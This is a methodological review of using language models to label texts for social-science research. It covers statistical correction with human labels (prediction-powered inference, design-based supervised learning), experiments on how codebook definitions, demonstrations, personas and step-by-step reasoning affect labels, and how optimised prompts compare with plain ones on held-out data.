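With human labels, a researcher can subtract the error that the prompts share. Suppose a model flags 34% of 10,000 texts. Let fᵢ be 1 if it flags text i and 0 if it doesn't, and let yᵢ be the label a human coder would give. The share the researcher wants is the average of yᵢ, which she can rewrite as

average of yᵢ = average of fᵢ − average of (fᵢ − yᵢ)

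She knows the first term on the right, 34%, because the model has labelled everything. The second term is the model's average error, which she can estimate by having people label a random sample and comparing their labels with the model's. Combining the two terms gives what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

In this case, coders label 400 randomly chosen texts and disagree with the model on 40 (10%). The model flags 28 texts that the coders do not, and the coders flag 12 that the model does not. The model's count is therefore too high by 16 texts out of 400, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected share is 30% instead of 34%.

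Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the 95% margin of error for this estimate:

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y)/n + variance of f/N)

The difference f − y is 1 for 28 texts, −1 for 12 and 0 for the rest. Its variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average, or 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.0984. The variance of f is 0.34 × 0.66 = 0.2244. With n = 400 and N = 10,000, the margin is 3.2 points. The second term applies only if the 10,000 texts are a sample from a larger population. Otherwise it drops out and the margin is about 3 points.

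If the researcher had used only the 400 human labels, their variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 would have given a margin of error of 4.5 points. She would have needed about 780 human labels to match the combined estimate's margin of 3.2 points, so adding the imperfect model labels narrowed the margin as much as about 380 more human labels would have.

The derivation does not assume a good prompt. The average error in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the average error in the whole collection, whatever the size or pattern of the errors. The table shows four hypothetical prompts applied to texts with a true share of 30%. Each prompt's corrected estimate would vary from sample to sample around an average of 30%.

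| Texts flagged | Labels that differ from the coders' | Average error (points) | Margin after correction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 0 | 2.4 |
| 34% | 10% | +4 | 3.2 |
| 40% | 20% | +10 | 4.4 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 5.4 |

For this purpose, a better prompt only narrows the interval. In the last row, the interval is wider than it would be with the human labels alone, because so many of the model's labels are wrong that subtracting the estimated error adds more noise than those labels remove.

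*PPI++* (2023) describes a remedy, which is to let the data decide how much weight the model's labels get:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share in all texts − model's share in the sample)

This is the difference estimator when λ = 1, and it uses only the human labels when λ = 0. The weight that minimises the variance depends on how strongly the two sets of labels are correlated. For the prompt in the last row, that weight is about 0.27, and the margin falls from 5.4 to 4.3 points. For the 34% prompt, it is about 0.72, and the margin falls from 3.2 to 2.9. In large samples, the estimator with this weight is never less precise than the human labels alone.

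### Unequal samples and regressions

A simple random sample is wasteful if the label is rare. If only 2% of speeches mention a wealth tax, 400 random speeches will contain about eight that do. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed for social scientists, allows the researcher to label some kinds of text more often than others. She must know each text's probability of selection, πᵢ, and it must be above zero. Each text then gets a corrected value:

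ỹᵢ = gᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ) × (yᵢ − gᵢ)

Rᵢ is 1 if a person has labelled the text and 0 if not. In the simplest case, gᵢ is the model's label. It can also be a prediction of the human label based on the outputs of several prompts or models and other facts about the document. Egami and colleagues train that predictor on one part of the human-labelled texts and apply it to another, in rotation, so that no text helps to predict its own label.

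In the 34% example, πᵢ is 400/10,000 = 0.04, so each observed error counts 25 times. A text that the model flagged and the coder did not gets the value 1 + 25 × (0 − 1) = −24. This makes no sense as a label for one text because it also accounts for errors in texts nobody checked. Over all 10,000 texts, the corrections add up to 25 × (−16) = −400, which lowers the average from 34% to 30%, as before. Because Rᵢ/πᵢ averages 1, the model's labels cancel out on average, even if they are badly biased, and the human labels remain.

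For rarer labels, the researcher might have coders read 200 of the flagged texts and 200 of the others. The formula gives the errors in each group the right weight. Picking texts by hand because they look interesting would invalidate the method, since their selection probabilities would be unknown.

The corrected values can also serve as the outcome in a regression, which matters because the model's errors may differ between groups. Suppose the 10,000 texts are split evenly between two parties, and the model flags 44% of the first party's texts and 24% of the second's. In the human sample, the model's share is 7 points too high for the first party and 1 point too high for the second. The corrected shares are 37% and 23%, so the gap between the parties shrinks from 20 points to 14. Subtracting the overall error of 4 points from both shares would have left the gap at 20.

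Ludwig and colleagues describe the general version for linear regression. The researcher regresses the model's labels on the variables of interest, regresses the model's errors in the human-labeled sample on the same variables, and subtracts the second set of coefficients from the first. Prediction-powered inference, developed by Angelopoulos and colleagues, extends the idea to medians, other quantiles and logistic regression. In each case, it corrects the equation that defines the estimate for the average error that the model's labels introduce.

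Comparing groups takes more labels than estimating an overall share. With 200 human labels per party and 10% disagreement in each, the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 6.4 points, compared with 8.9 using the human labels alone. How well such intervals perform on real datasets is covered later, with other evidence on statistical conclusions.

### Choosing a prompt and correcting it with the same labels

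The guarantee holds only if the prompt did not depend on the labels used for the correction. A prompt revised until it fits the 400 texts will make fewer errors on them than on the other 9,600, so the estimated correction will be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) calls this reuse of labels double-dipping. In its tests on house prices, training the prediction model on data also used for the correction produced intervals that were too narrow and missed the true value too often.

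Ludwig and colleagues are less strict. They suggest that the human sample can help to choose the prompt with the smallest bias as well as to correct the estimate. Using the same sample for both probably does little harm when choosing between three prompts with 400 texts, but the harm grows with the number of candidates, and automatic search may try hundreds.

Using separate samples avoids the problem but leaves fewer labels for each purpose. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a way to use every label for both training and correction. For prompts, this would mean dividing the 400 texts into five groups, letting software choose a prompt using four of them, measuring that prompt's errors on the fifth, and repeating until each group has served as the test. This suits automatic search, which can start afresh each time, but not a person who has already read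 all 400 texts.

A fixed prompt also limits a researcher's freedom to search for a result she likes. Without correction, two prompts can estimate different quantities, and she can report whichever supports her hypothesis. Ludwig and colleagues argue that after correction, every prompt estimates the result her own measurement procedure would have given. Corrected estimates still differ by chance, so she could compute 50 and report the largest. Naming the prompt before seeing any result prevents this.

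### The cost of human labels

One objection to validation is that it requires human coding, which language models were supposed to make unnecessary. Precise estimates also need many human labels. Reducing the margin of error in the 34% example from 3.2 points to 2 would take about 1,200, compared with about 2,000 without the model, which is a useful but not dramatic saving. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the sample size and warns that researchers who treat model labels as if they were human ones will collect too few.

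Supporters of validation can reply that the other approaches need human labels too. Prompt search uses hundreds of them, and a held-out test needs some even if the prompt took five minutes to write. The same random sample of labeled items can both test a frozen prompt and correct the estimate it produces. For a small collection, it may be more sensible not to use a model, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that manual annotation can be cheaper and more efficient for smaller projects.

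They also describe a compromise in which a strong model drafts the reference labels and people verify them. This saves time, but it weakens the check if people tend to accept plausible drafts. The errors people miss are then likely to be ones the annotating model also makes.

### When the human labels are ambiguous

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Egami and colleagues list this as a limitation, and it is a serious one for concepts that trained coders disagree about. If a second coder would have flagged 36% of the texts, the corrected estimate of 30% accurately reflects only the first coder's judgments.

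One reply is that the researcher was always measuring a particular interpretation of the texts under a particular codebook. Two researchers who would label the same speeches differently by hand are measuring different things, and no prompt could reconcile their results. This reply keeps the statistics sound, but the researcher still has to explain why anyone should prefer her interpretation.

Nakamura and colleagues reply differently, using the ranges described earlier. Suppose the coders in the 34% example judge 40 of the 400 texts to be ambiguous and have labelled half of those positive. Before allowing for sampling error, the corrected share is 25% if all the ambiguous texts are counted as negative and 35% if they are all counted as positive. Collecting more human labels would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range.

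Their reanalysis of United Nations speeches about climate change shows how much this can matter. The original study examined which countries present climate change as a security issue, focusing on the permanent members of the Security Council and small island states. Seven open models labelled 4,525 passages, and Nakamura and colleagues reviewed a random 200 by hand. They judged 24 of these ambiguous, even with a new codebook based on the research literature. A typical difficulty was deciding whether calling climate change a "grave threat to humankind's survival" presents it as a security issue if the speaker mentions no security institution.

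They estimated the ambiguity of the other passages as described earlier, then calculated a range for each regression coefficient. A coefficient is a weighted sum of the labels, so they found its lowest value by labelling ambiguous passages positive where their weight was negative and negative where their weight was positive. The opposite labels gave the highest value. The range was wide enough that an estimated effect could change sign. Design-based supervised learning gave a much narrower interval for the same data because it assumes that every passage has one correct label.

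The range covers the worst case, in which every ambiguous passage is labeled in whichever way moves the result most. That is unlikely if the passages are ambiguous for unrelated reasons. Nakamura and colleagues reject averaging over the possible labels, arguing that any average requires deciding how much weight each interpretation deserves. A reader willing to make that decision could justify a narrower range.

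### Themes and summaries

The correction also works only when one output can be subtracted from the other. This is possible with a human label and a model label for the same speech, but not with two summaries of that speech or two lists of themes from the same interviews.

Human ratings can fill part of the gap. Song and colleagues list ratings of model outputs, such as scores for factual accuracy or helpfulness, as one use of prediction-powered inference. If a pipeline has produced 10,000 summaries, a judge model can rate all of them and people can rate a random 400. The difference estimator then estimates the average rating people would have given the whole set, even if the judge is too generous. This measures the quality of the summaries but doesn't improve them. Corrections to labels have the same limit, since a corrected share of 30% doesn't identify which texts were wrongly flagged.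 Someone who has to act on individual texts still depends on the accuracy of each label, and therefore on the prompt.

Themes are harder to check. Once a model has proposed a list of themes, a researcher can define each one, label the interviews accordingly, and correct the frequencies using a sample labeled by people. But these steps won't show whether the model missed an important theme. To find that out, someone has to read a sample of the interviews without seeing the list.

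## Which parts of the written instructions affect the labels

Anyone who needs accurate labels for individual texts, not just a corrected total, still has to decide what to write in the prompt. The usual advice is to define every category, add worked examples, give the model an expert role and ask it to reason step by step. Adding an expert role takes a minute, but writing a good codebook of category definitions can take months. Experiments that change one part of the prompt at a time suggest which of these additions are worth the effort.

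### Definitions and coding rules

Definitions help most when the label names don't make the rules for using them clear. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on news reports about political events. The models had to classify what one named actor did to another, using 15 categories whose rules are hard to guess from their names. For example, when an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the correct label is THREATEN. Staging the strike is labeled PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations is labeled YIELD.

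With label names alone, the average F1 score was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and examples and rules for borderline cases raised it further to 0.633. When He and colleagues merged the 15 categories into cooperation and conflict, the whole gain shrank to two points, from 0.893 to 0.914, because a model can recognise an assault as conflict without a codebook.

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found a similar pattern with a larger model. They used sentences from party manifestos, US news reports of protests, and reports of political violence in Pakistan. The table gives Llama-3.3-70B's F1 scores on test data, with common categories counting for more. Retrieved demonstrations are the human-labelled texts most similar to the one the model is labelling.

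| Prompt | Manifestos (49 labels) | Protests (8 labels) | Political violence (12 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 0.443 | 0.664 | 0.591 |
| Codebook | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Retrieved demonstrations only | 0.610 | 0.685 | 0.805 |
| Codebook and retrieved demonstrations | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
| Most common label among the retrieved texts, no language model | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

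The codebook raised the score by 11 points on political violence, where the categories depend on who attacked whom and how. It made no reliable difference on protests, where the score fell slightly on the test data and rose slightly, from 0.665 to 0.682, on a separate development set. The model may already get most of the information it can use from category names such as "rally" and "march".

Older models also gained unevenly from definitions. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) tested 16 prompts per task for most of the tasks in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*. Adding definitions raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 53% to 68% when it classified the framing of news about gun violence, but made no difference when it classified whether one tweet supports, denies, questions or comments on another.

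### Finding the faulty rule

Even a long codebook can contain a bad rule, and an overall score won't show which one. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose an audit that starts from the model's errors. The researcher finds the categories with the worst scores, checks which other categories the model confuses them with, and reads five to ten texts for each pattern of confusion. She then decides whether the model broke a clear rule, the codebook was unclear, the human label was doubtful, or the concept's definition left the question open. She rewrites the codebook only where its wording was at fault, and tests the new version on held-out data.

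Tai and Li applied this to the same codebook for political violence, again with Llama-3.3-70B. The weakest category was "Other", which the codebook defined mainly by what it excluded. The entry for assassination was partly responsible because it covered any body found with bullet wounds, even if nothing suggested that the victim had been targeted. They stated when to use "Other" and changed the rule about bodies to require deliberate targeting. On held-out reports, the F1 score for "Other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, and the score for riots rose from 0.725 to 0.771, although they had not edited the entry for riots. The average over all categories barely changed.

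They did not rewrite the rule for another weak category, government attacks on civilians. The model often missed these attacks, but the human coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses. Rewriting the rule to match those labels might have raised the score without improving the measurement.

The second codebook sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit, shares it, shifts blame or just describes. Its original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Some of the rules evidently existed only in the first team's discussions, which a model can't access either.

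The effect of a revision can also depend on the model. Tai and Li revised the credit-sharing entry to fix errors by Gemma 4, Google's open model. The revision raised Gemma's score for that category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029, along with Llama's score for credit-claiming by 0.054. The changes to the political violence codebook were written for Llama but helped both models.

### Demonstrations

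Whether demonstrations help depends on where they come from. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, used the fixed examples in each task's codebook. They tested six open models with 20 to 72 billion parameters on four political science tasks:

- how far a speaker in the EU's Council of finance ministers approves of a proposal, on a five-point scale
- whether a sentence from a European Parliament speech mentions environmental damage, and how close or distant it makes the damage seem
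- whether a newspaper article gives a positive or negative picture of the US economy
- which of eight policy topics a speech in New Zealand's parliament is about.

Adding the examples lowered accuracy in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task. On policy topics, all six models did worse, by 1.4 to 7 points. This may be because the examples for that task were sentences from party manifestos in several countries, while the texts to be labeled were whole speeches from New Zealand. One example for the approval task also looks confusing. It uses a speaker who "fully" supports Malta's position to illustrate partial approval, which makes sense only to someone who knows what Malta had proposed.

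Mishra and colleagues instead chose new demonstrations for every text. Their software converts each text into a vector, finds the 8 to 20 human-labelled texts with the most similar vectors, and puts them in the prompt with their labels. These demonstrations helped much more than the codebook, as the table shows. Randomly chosen demonstrations gave a clear gain only on political violence.

Much of the gain from retrieval seems to come from human coders' earlier decisions about similar texts. Taking the most common label among the retrieved texts, without a language model, beat the codebook prompt on two of the three tasks and nearly matched it on the third (bottom row of the table). Retrieval also needs many labelled texts. Mishra and colleagues searched 4,700 to 21,000 per task, and a researcher with 400 would probably find much poorer matches.

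A model can also follow the demonstrations when they contradict the codebook. Mishra and colleagues swapped two labels in the demonstrations, such as ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM, but left the correct definitions in the prompt. Of the texts that Llama-3.3-70B had given either label before the swap, 79% changed to the other label on political violence, 20% on protests and 9% on manifestos. Someone who revises a definition but keeps the old demonstrations may therefore still get the old labels.

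### Personas and step-by-step reasoning

McLaren and colleagues also tested two popular additions to the prompt. In one, a persona, they told the model it was an expert political scientist and experienced annotator. In the other, they asked it to reason step by step before answering. They tried both with every model on every task and kept the codebook's examples in all the prompts. They conclude that "interaction effects dominate main effects". A main effect is the average change over all models and tasks, and an interaction is how much the change depends on the particular model and task. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model gained or lost from step-by-step reasoning.

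| Model | Approval | Environmental damage | Economic news | Policy topic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | +4.2 | −3.2 | −1.0 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| GPT-OSS | +0.3 | +0.9 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Gemma 3 | +1.7 | −4.9 | −0.7 | +4.4 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | −2.1 | +7.6 | +1.6 | +7.1 | +3.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +5.8 | +2.4 |
| Qwen 3 | +4.0 | −0.6 | +1.6 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| Average | +1.6 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +3.1 | +1.4 |

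The main effect is an average gain of 1.4 points, but individual results range from a loss of 4.9 to a gain of 7.6. On environmental damage, the average is almost zero because a large gain for Llama cancels losses for Gemma and DeepSeek. A researcher could not use the average to predict the effect for her own model and task. Some of the differences are probably noise, since McLaren and colleagues ran each combination only once, with random sampling, and the economic news task has only 420 articles.

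Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 gained the most on average, and neither had been trained to reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and Qwen 3 had been, so the request may have added little to what they already did. Gemma 3 does not fit this explanation, because it had no such training but still gained almost nothing.

The persona had even less effect. It changed accuracy by less than three points in 23 of the 24 combinations, with an average gain of 0.2 points. The exception was Llama 3.1 on environmental damage, where accuracy fell by 8.1 points.

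McLaren and colleagues report mostly F1 scores, which vary more than accuracy does. On economic news, step-by-step reasoning lowered DeepSeek-R1's F1 score from 0.713 to 0.474, but its accuracy fell only from 72.9% to 71.9%. McLaren and colleagues suggest that the model may have second-guessed correct first judgments, but the way the software averages scores is a more likely cause. The F1 score for this task is the mean of one score for "positive" and one for "negative". If a few answers match neither label, the software may count them as a third category with a score of zero and divide the sum by three instead of two, which would turn an average of 0.711 into 0.474. Llama 3.1's F1 score on the same task rose from 0.474 to 0.726, while its accuracy rose by only 1.6 points. Part of what looks like an interaction between prompt and model may therefore be a formatting problem of the kind that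 Hua and colleagues described.

Accuracy can hide failures on rare categories, and 89% of the sentences in the environmental task mention no damage. He and colleagues' results also depend on the measure. Adding step-by-step reasoning to their fullest codebook lowered F1 from 0.633 to 0.477, but on a subset of 312 reports, accuracy was slightly higher with the reasoning (64.2%) than without it (61.9%).

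### Scores, explanations and the order of entries

Atreja and colleagues found larger effects from changing the form of the answer. Asking GPT-3.5 for a probability for every label, instead of the label itself, lowered its accuracy on all four of their tasks. On the tweets, accuracy fell from 70% to 53%.

Asking for an explanation changed the distribution of labels. On film reviews, GPT-3.5 labelled 20% of the texts neutral when it gave only a label and 54% when it also had to explain its choice. Human annotators labelled 18% neutral. A study of public opinion that used the second prompt would have found that most people were neutral. *What's in a Prompt?* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, added GPT-4o and kept both conclusions. All of these models are now old, so the size of the effects is mainly of historical interest. Comparing the distribution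 of labels before and after a change to the output format is still an easy precaution.

The order of the codebook entries also affects the labels, at least for small models. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their fullest codebook, 21.2% of the labels changed, but accuracy hardly changed, going from 61.9% to 62.5%.

### Errors that better prompts leave in place

Even a good definition may not change how a model labels a particular text. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) tested nine models on five sets of online comments, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive language. The first prompt named only the concept. Later prompts added the dataset's definition, labelled examples or both, and some used examples chosen by optimisation software. The later prompts corrected 34.8% of the labels that were wrong under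 the first prompt.

Prompts were less likely to fix errors the model made with high stated confidence. They fixed about 52% of errors made at a stated confidence of 60 to 70%, but only 21% of those made at above 90%.

The 34.8% figure counts the errors that new prompts fixed but leaves out the correct labels they made wrong. Adding the right definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. If it fixed 34.8% of the errors, accuracy should have risen by almost 7 points, so it must also have made about 5 points' worth of correct labels wrong. The 34.8% is also a rough average that probably includes some deliberately mismatched definitions, because the published counts imply eight prompts per error and only five kinds of prompt used suitable definitions or examples. Some of the errors may also be defensible readings, given how much people disagree about toxicity.

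Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*, used mismatched definitions to test whether models respond to a definition at all, and found that they do. They give the example of "you are awful at this", which may be toxic in an online game but isn't hate speech, because it targets no protected group. The models flagged 7 to 12 points fewer comments than the human coders had under narrow definitions that required such a target, and 9 to 13 points more under the broadest definitions. The models' stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout, so it didn't indicate when the definition was the wrong one.

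Accuracy was not a reliable way to detect a mismatched definition either. One such definition, written for comments on Fox News articles, averaged 82.6% accuracy, slightly above the 82.0% for the correct definitions.

### Correct labels without the researcher's definition

A model that labels a protest report correctly may have applied the codebook's definition of a protest or relied on what the word "protest" usually means. Both normally lead to the same label, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Mishra and colleagues separated them by moving each definition in the codebook to a different label, so that the description of a rally might appear under the name MARCH. A model that follows the codebook should then label a rally as MARCH, while one that relies on the familiar name will still answer RALLY.

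Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 protest reports under ten such rearrangements. It followed the new definition for 10.75% of the reports and kept the original label for 55.80%. Nearly all its other answers were labels that fitted neither. With eight labels, random guessing would have matched the new definitions about 12.5% of the time. In a smaller test with 200 reports and one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definition for 24.5% of the reports and kept the original label for 57%.

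This is an artificial test, since no researcher would define a march as a rally, and a human coder might assume that the codebook contained a mistake. In a similar test, He and colleagues got F1 scores below 0.2, but parts of their prompts still used the old label names, so the models had contradictory instructions. Casanova and colleagues adjusted the boundary of a familiar word, which is much closer to what researchers usually need, and the models responded to the change.

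Still, the shuffled codebooks show that accuracy can be a poor guide to how much a model uses the definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained two small models on thousands of human-labelled texts from each dataset. With the normal codebook, training improved the F1 score in all six combinations of model and dataset. With shuffled codebooks, the trained models kept the original labels 5 to 29 points more often than before training, and they followed the new definitions clearly more often in only one combination, by 2 points. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) compares two models that both scored about 0.77 with normal definitions. After a shuffle, the model with ordinary instruction training kept 21% of its score, and the one trained specifically to use definitions kept 68%.

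The strongest current models are much better at following a stated definition. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, used 1,244 questions that give a word a new meaning to test whether models apply it. GPT-6 Astra applied the new meaning on 99.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Terra on 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 63.0%. These short questions, each with one explicit redefinition, are simpler than a codebook with 12 overlapping categories, but these scores make it doubtful that Mistral-7B's result holds for frontier models.

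Real documents were harder. Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra about commercial contracts, which often narrow the meaning of ordinary words. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names listed in an exhibit, so the distributor has no duty to report misuse of a similar, unlisted name. Adding the contract's definitions to the prompt raised accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%. It corrected 163 of the 320 wrong answers but made 83 correct answers wrong. Some of the remaining errors may come from flaws in the questions, which a language model drafted, or from definitions that refer to other parts of the contract.

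The same study gives the clearest case for writing definitions down. Wu and Xiao invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, then asked questions without supplying the definitions. GPT-6 Astra got 4% of the questions wrong when a word had its usual meaning and 37% wrong when the vocabulary had redefined a common word. Even a more capable model would have had no access to the invented meanings. In a test with DeepSeek V4 Flash, supplying the definitions raised accuracy from 70% to 97%, while having the model write its own definitions first raised it only to 71%.

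A researcher's effort is therefore best spent where her concept departs from ordinary usage. If she defines the left as wanting a larger role for the state, the call for arms subsidies in the earlier example counts as left-wing. Most readers would probably call such a speech right-wing, and a model that ignores her definition may do the same. If 200 of her 10,000 speeches are of this kind, mislabelling them all lowers accuracy by only 2 points. But if all 200 come from a party with 1,000 speeches, the estimate for that party will be 20 points off. A random sample would probably contain too few of these speeches for her to notice the problem. She can test for it by collecting a few dozen speeches that her definition and ordinary usage would label differently, and scoring the model on those alone. If it fails there, demonstrations that follow her definition are worth trying. When Mishra and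 colleagues relabelled the demonstrations to match a fully shuffled codebook, Mistral-7B's F1 score against the new labels rose from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70.

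## Whether optimised prompts beat plain ones on new data

Once the researcher has written her definitions and chosen her examples, she could let software search for a better prompt. Developers of such software often report gains of 10 points or more, but many of their searches started from very short prompts. Independent tests are less favourable overall, and they also show how easily chance can make a search look successful.

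### The best of twenty equal prompts

The best score among many prompts tends to overestimate how well the winning prompt will do on new data. Suppose software writes 20 prompts that would all label 80% of speeches correctly in the long run, and scores each one on 100 labelled speeches. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the winner should score about 80 + 1.87 × 4 = 87.5%. On new speeches it will fall back to 80%. With 400 labelled speeches, the standard error is 2 points and the winner scores about 83.7%.

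Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part:

genuine share of the lead = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the prompts' true accuracies and e is the standard deviation of the noise in each prompt's score. If s is 2 points and e is 4, the share is 20%. The winner of 20 prompts will lead the average by about 8.4 points on the scored speeches, but by only 1.7 points on new ones. If the researcher had enough labels to reduce e to 1 point, the winner would lead by 4.2 points on the scored speeches and by 3.3 points on new ones.

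Hu and Tang measured the effect in GEPA, the search method that rewrites prompts based on the model's errors. They ran it with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, and scored the prompts it selected on 600 items that GEPA had not used. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Starting prompt | Validation items | Task | Gain on validation items (points) | Gain on 600 new items (points) |
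|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 16 | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Short | 16 | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Short | 16 | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Already optimised | 16 | TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Already optimised | 16 | Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| Already optimised | 256 | TREC | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Already optimised | 256 | Banking77 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Sixteen items is very few, but gains on larger validation sets can also fail to carry over to new data. In one search described in *SPLICE* (2026), the score on a five-grade sentiment task rose from 54.0% to 59.9% on the validation items but only from 56.2% to 56.3% on the test items.

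GEPA's developers reported accuracy on separate test items, so this error does not affect their published gains. It is more of a risk for a user who runs the software on her own data and trusts the validation score it prints. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused items removed the average bias, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

### What a fair comparison needs

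Held-out items remove the bias but not the noise, which a paired test handles better than a comparison of two separate accuracies. McNemar's test uses the labels both prompts give to the same items, and counts only the items that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If the prompts were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour one as the other.

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models and reported how many answers the new prompts fixed and broke. On a test of precise instruction-following, the new prompt for GPT-4.1 mini fixed 12 answers and broke two. If the old and new prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would have a probability of about 0.013. On a legal task about hearsay, the new prompt for the same model fixed seven answers and broke six, which is no evidence of improvement,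 even though its validation score had risen by 20 points. Across the 17 searches that returned an edited prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation items and 5.2 on test items.

A single search is also weak evidence, because another search may produce a different prompt. *FLARE* (2026) tested prompts for labelling emotions with GPT-5-Chat. The plain prompt's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points across runs. Prompts from repeated GEPA searches averaged 10.7 points higher, but their accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. The researcher will deploy only one of these prompts, so she needs to know the spread as well as the average.

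The comparison should also start from a plain prompt that a competent person would write. Hu and Tang had Qwen3.5-4B revise an already competent instruction using 16 selection items. Accuracy appeared to rise by 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77 in the first four runs. On new items, it fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. Finally, each method should get a similar budget, since a method that tests twice as many prompts may win for that reason alone.

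### Plain, few-shot and optimised prompts on six datasets

In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) met several of these conditions. They ran GPT-4o mini at temperature zero on 200 test items from each of six datasets. They used other items from the same datasets, in sets of 100, 200 and 300, as demonstrations or as material for the search.

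The few-shot prompts contained the whole set of examples, while the retrieval prompts contained only the five most similar to the item in question. The optimiser revised the prompt in response to errors, as ProTeGi does, and used half of its examples for validation. The table gives accuracy in percent with sets of 300 examples.

| Dataset | Plain | Few-shot | Retrieved examples | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
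| Elementary mathematics | 54.5 | 58.5 | 66.0 | 53.0 |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 | 77.5 |
| Following directions | 66.5 | 71.5 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 90.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 89.5 |
| Social situations | 77.5 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Fact checking | 80.5 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 79.5 |
| Average | 74.5 | 76.9 | 78.3 | 74.0 |

With the smaller sets, the optimised prompts averaged 74.1% and 74.3%. This amounts to three to six fewer correct answers out of 1,200 than with the plain prompts, so the two kinds of prompt were practically tied.

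Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best configuration on any dataset where one configuration was clearly first. This is weak evidence about plain prompts, because the top two were often versions of the same technique, such as few-shot prompts with 300 and with 100 examples. The prompt with retrieved examples produced 46 more correct answers than the plain prompt. That difference would be significant unless one prompt was right and the other wrong on more than about 40% of the items. The gain also suggests that retrieval can help with a pool of 300 labelled texts, far fewer than the thousands that Mishra and colleagues searched.

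The study is weaker evidence against prompt search in general. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and it both revised the prompts and answered the questions. Krazius and colleagues built their own version of PE2, a published optimiser, because its code was not available, and they limited it to three rounds. The plain prompts also specified the permitted answers, so the optimiser had few formatting errors to fix.

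### Searches with newer models

Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, tested newer reasoning models. Their own method is a structured search that treats a prompt as a set of parts, such as the role, constraints, examples and output rules, and tries different settings for each. They ran it both from the plain prompt and from a version already changed by rules meant to suit the model's strengths and weaknesses. The scores below, from 0 to 1, are averages over several searches with Qwen3.8-Flash.

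| Task | Plain | Handwritten | Search from plain prompt | Search from changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 0.667 | 0.669 | 0.666 | 0.309 |
| Contract extraction | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.704 |
| Mathematics | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.777 |

Searching from the plain prompt gained nothing. Searching from the changed prompt was risky. Three of five searches on financial analysis ended with scores of 0.13 to 0.14, and one of three on contracts ended at 0.17. Both searches used the structured representation that Yang and Li credit with preventing such collapses, and only the starting prompt differed. A more plausible explanation is that the advance rules damaged the prompt and a search with a budget of eight could not always repair it.

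Most of these runs used only five examples for the search, eight for validation and 20 for the final test, so the lack of a significant gain doesn't rule out a real one. However, the plain prompt and the search that started from it had very similar scores.

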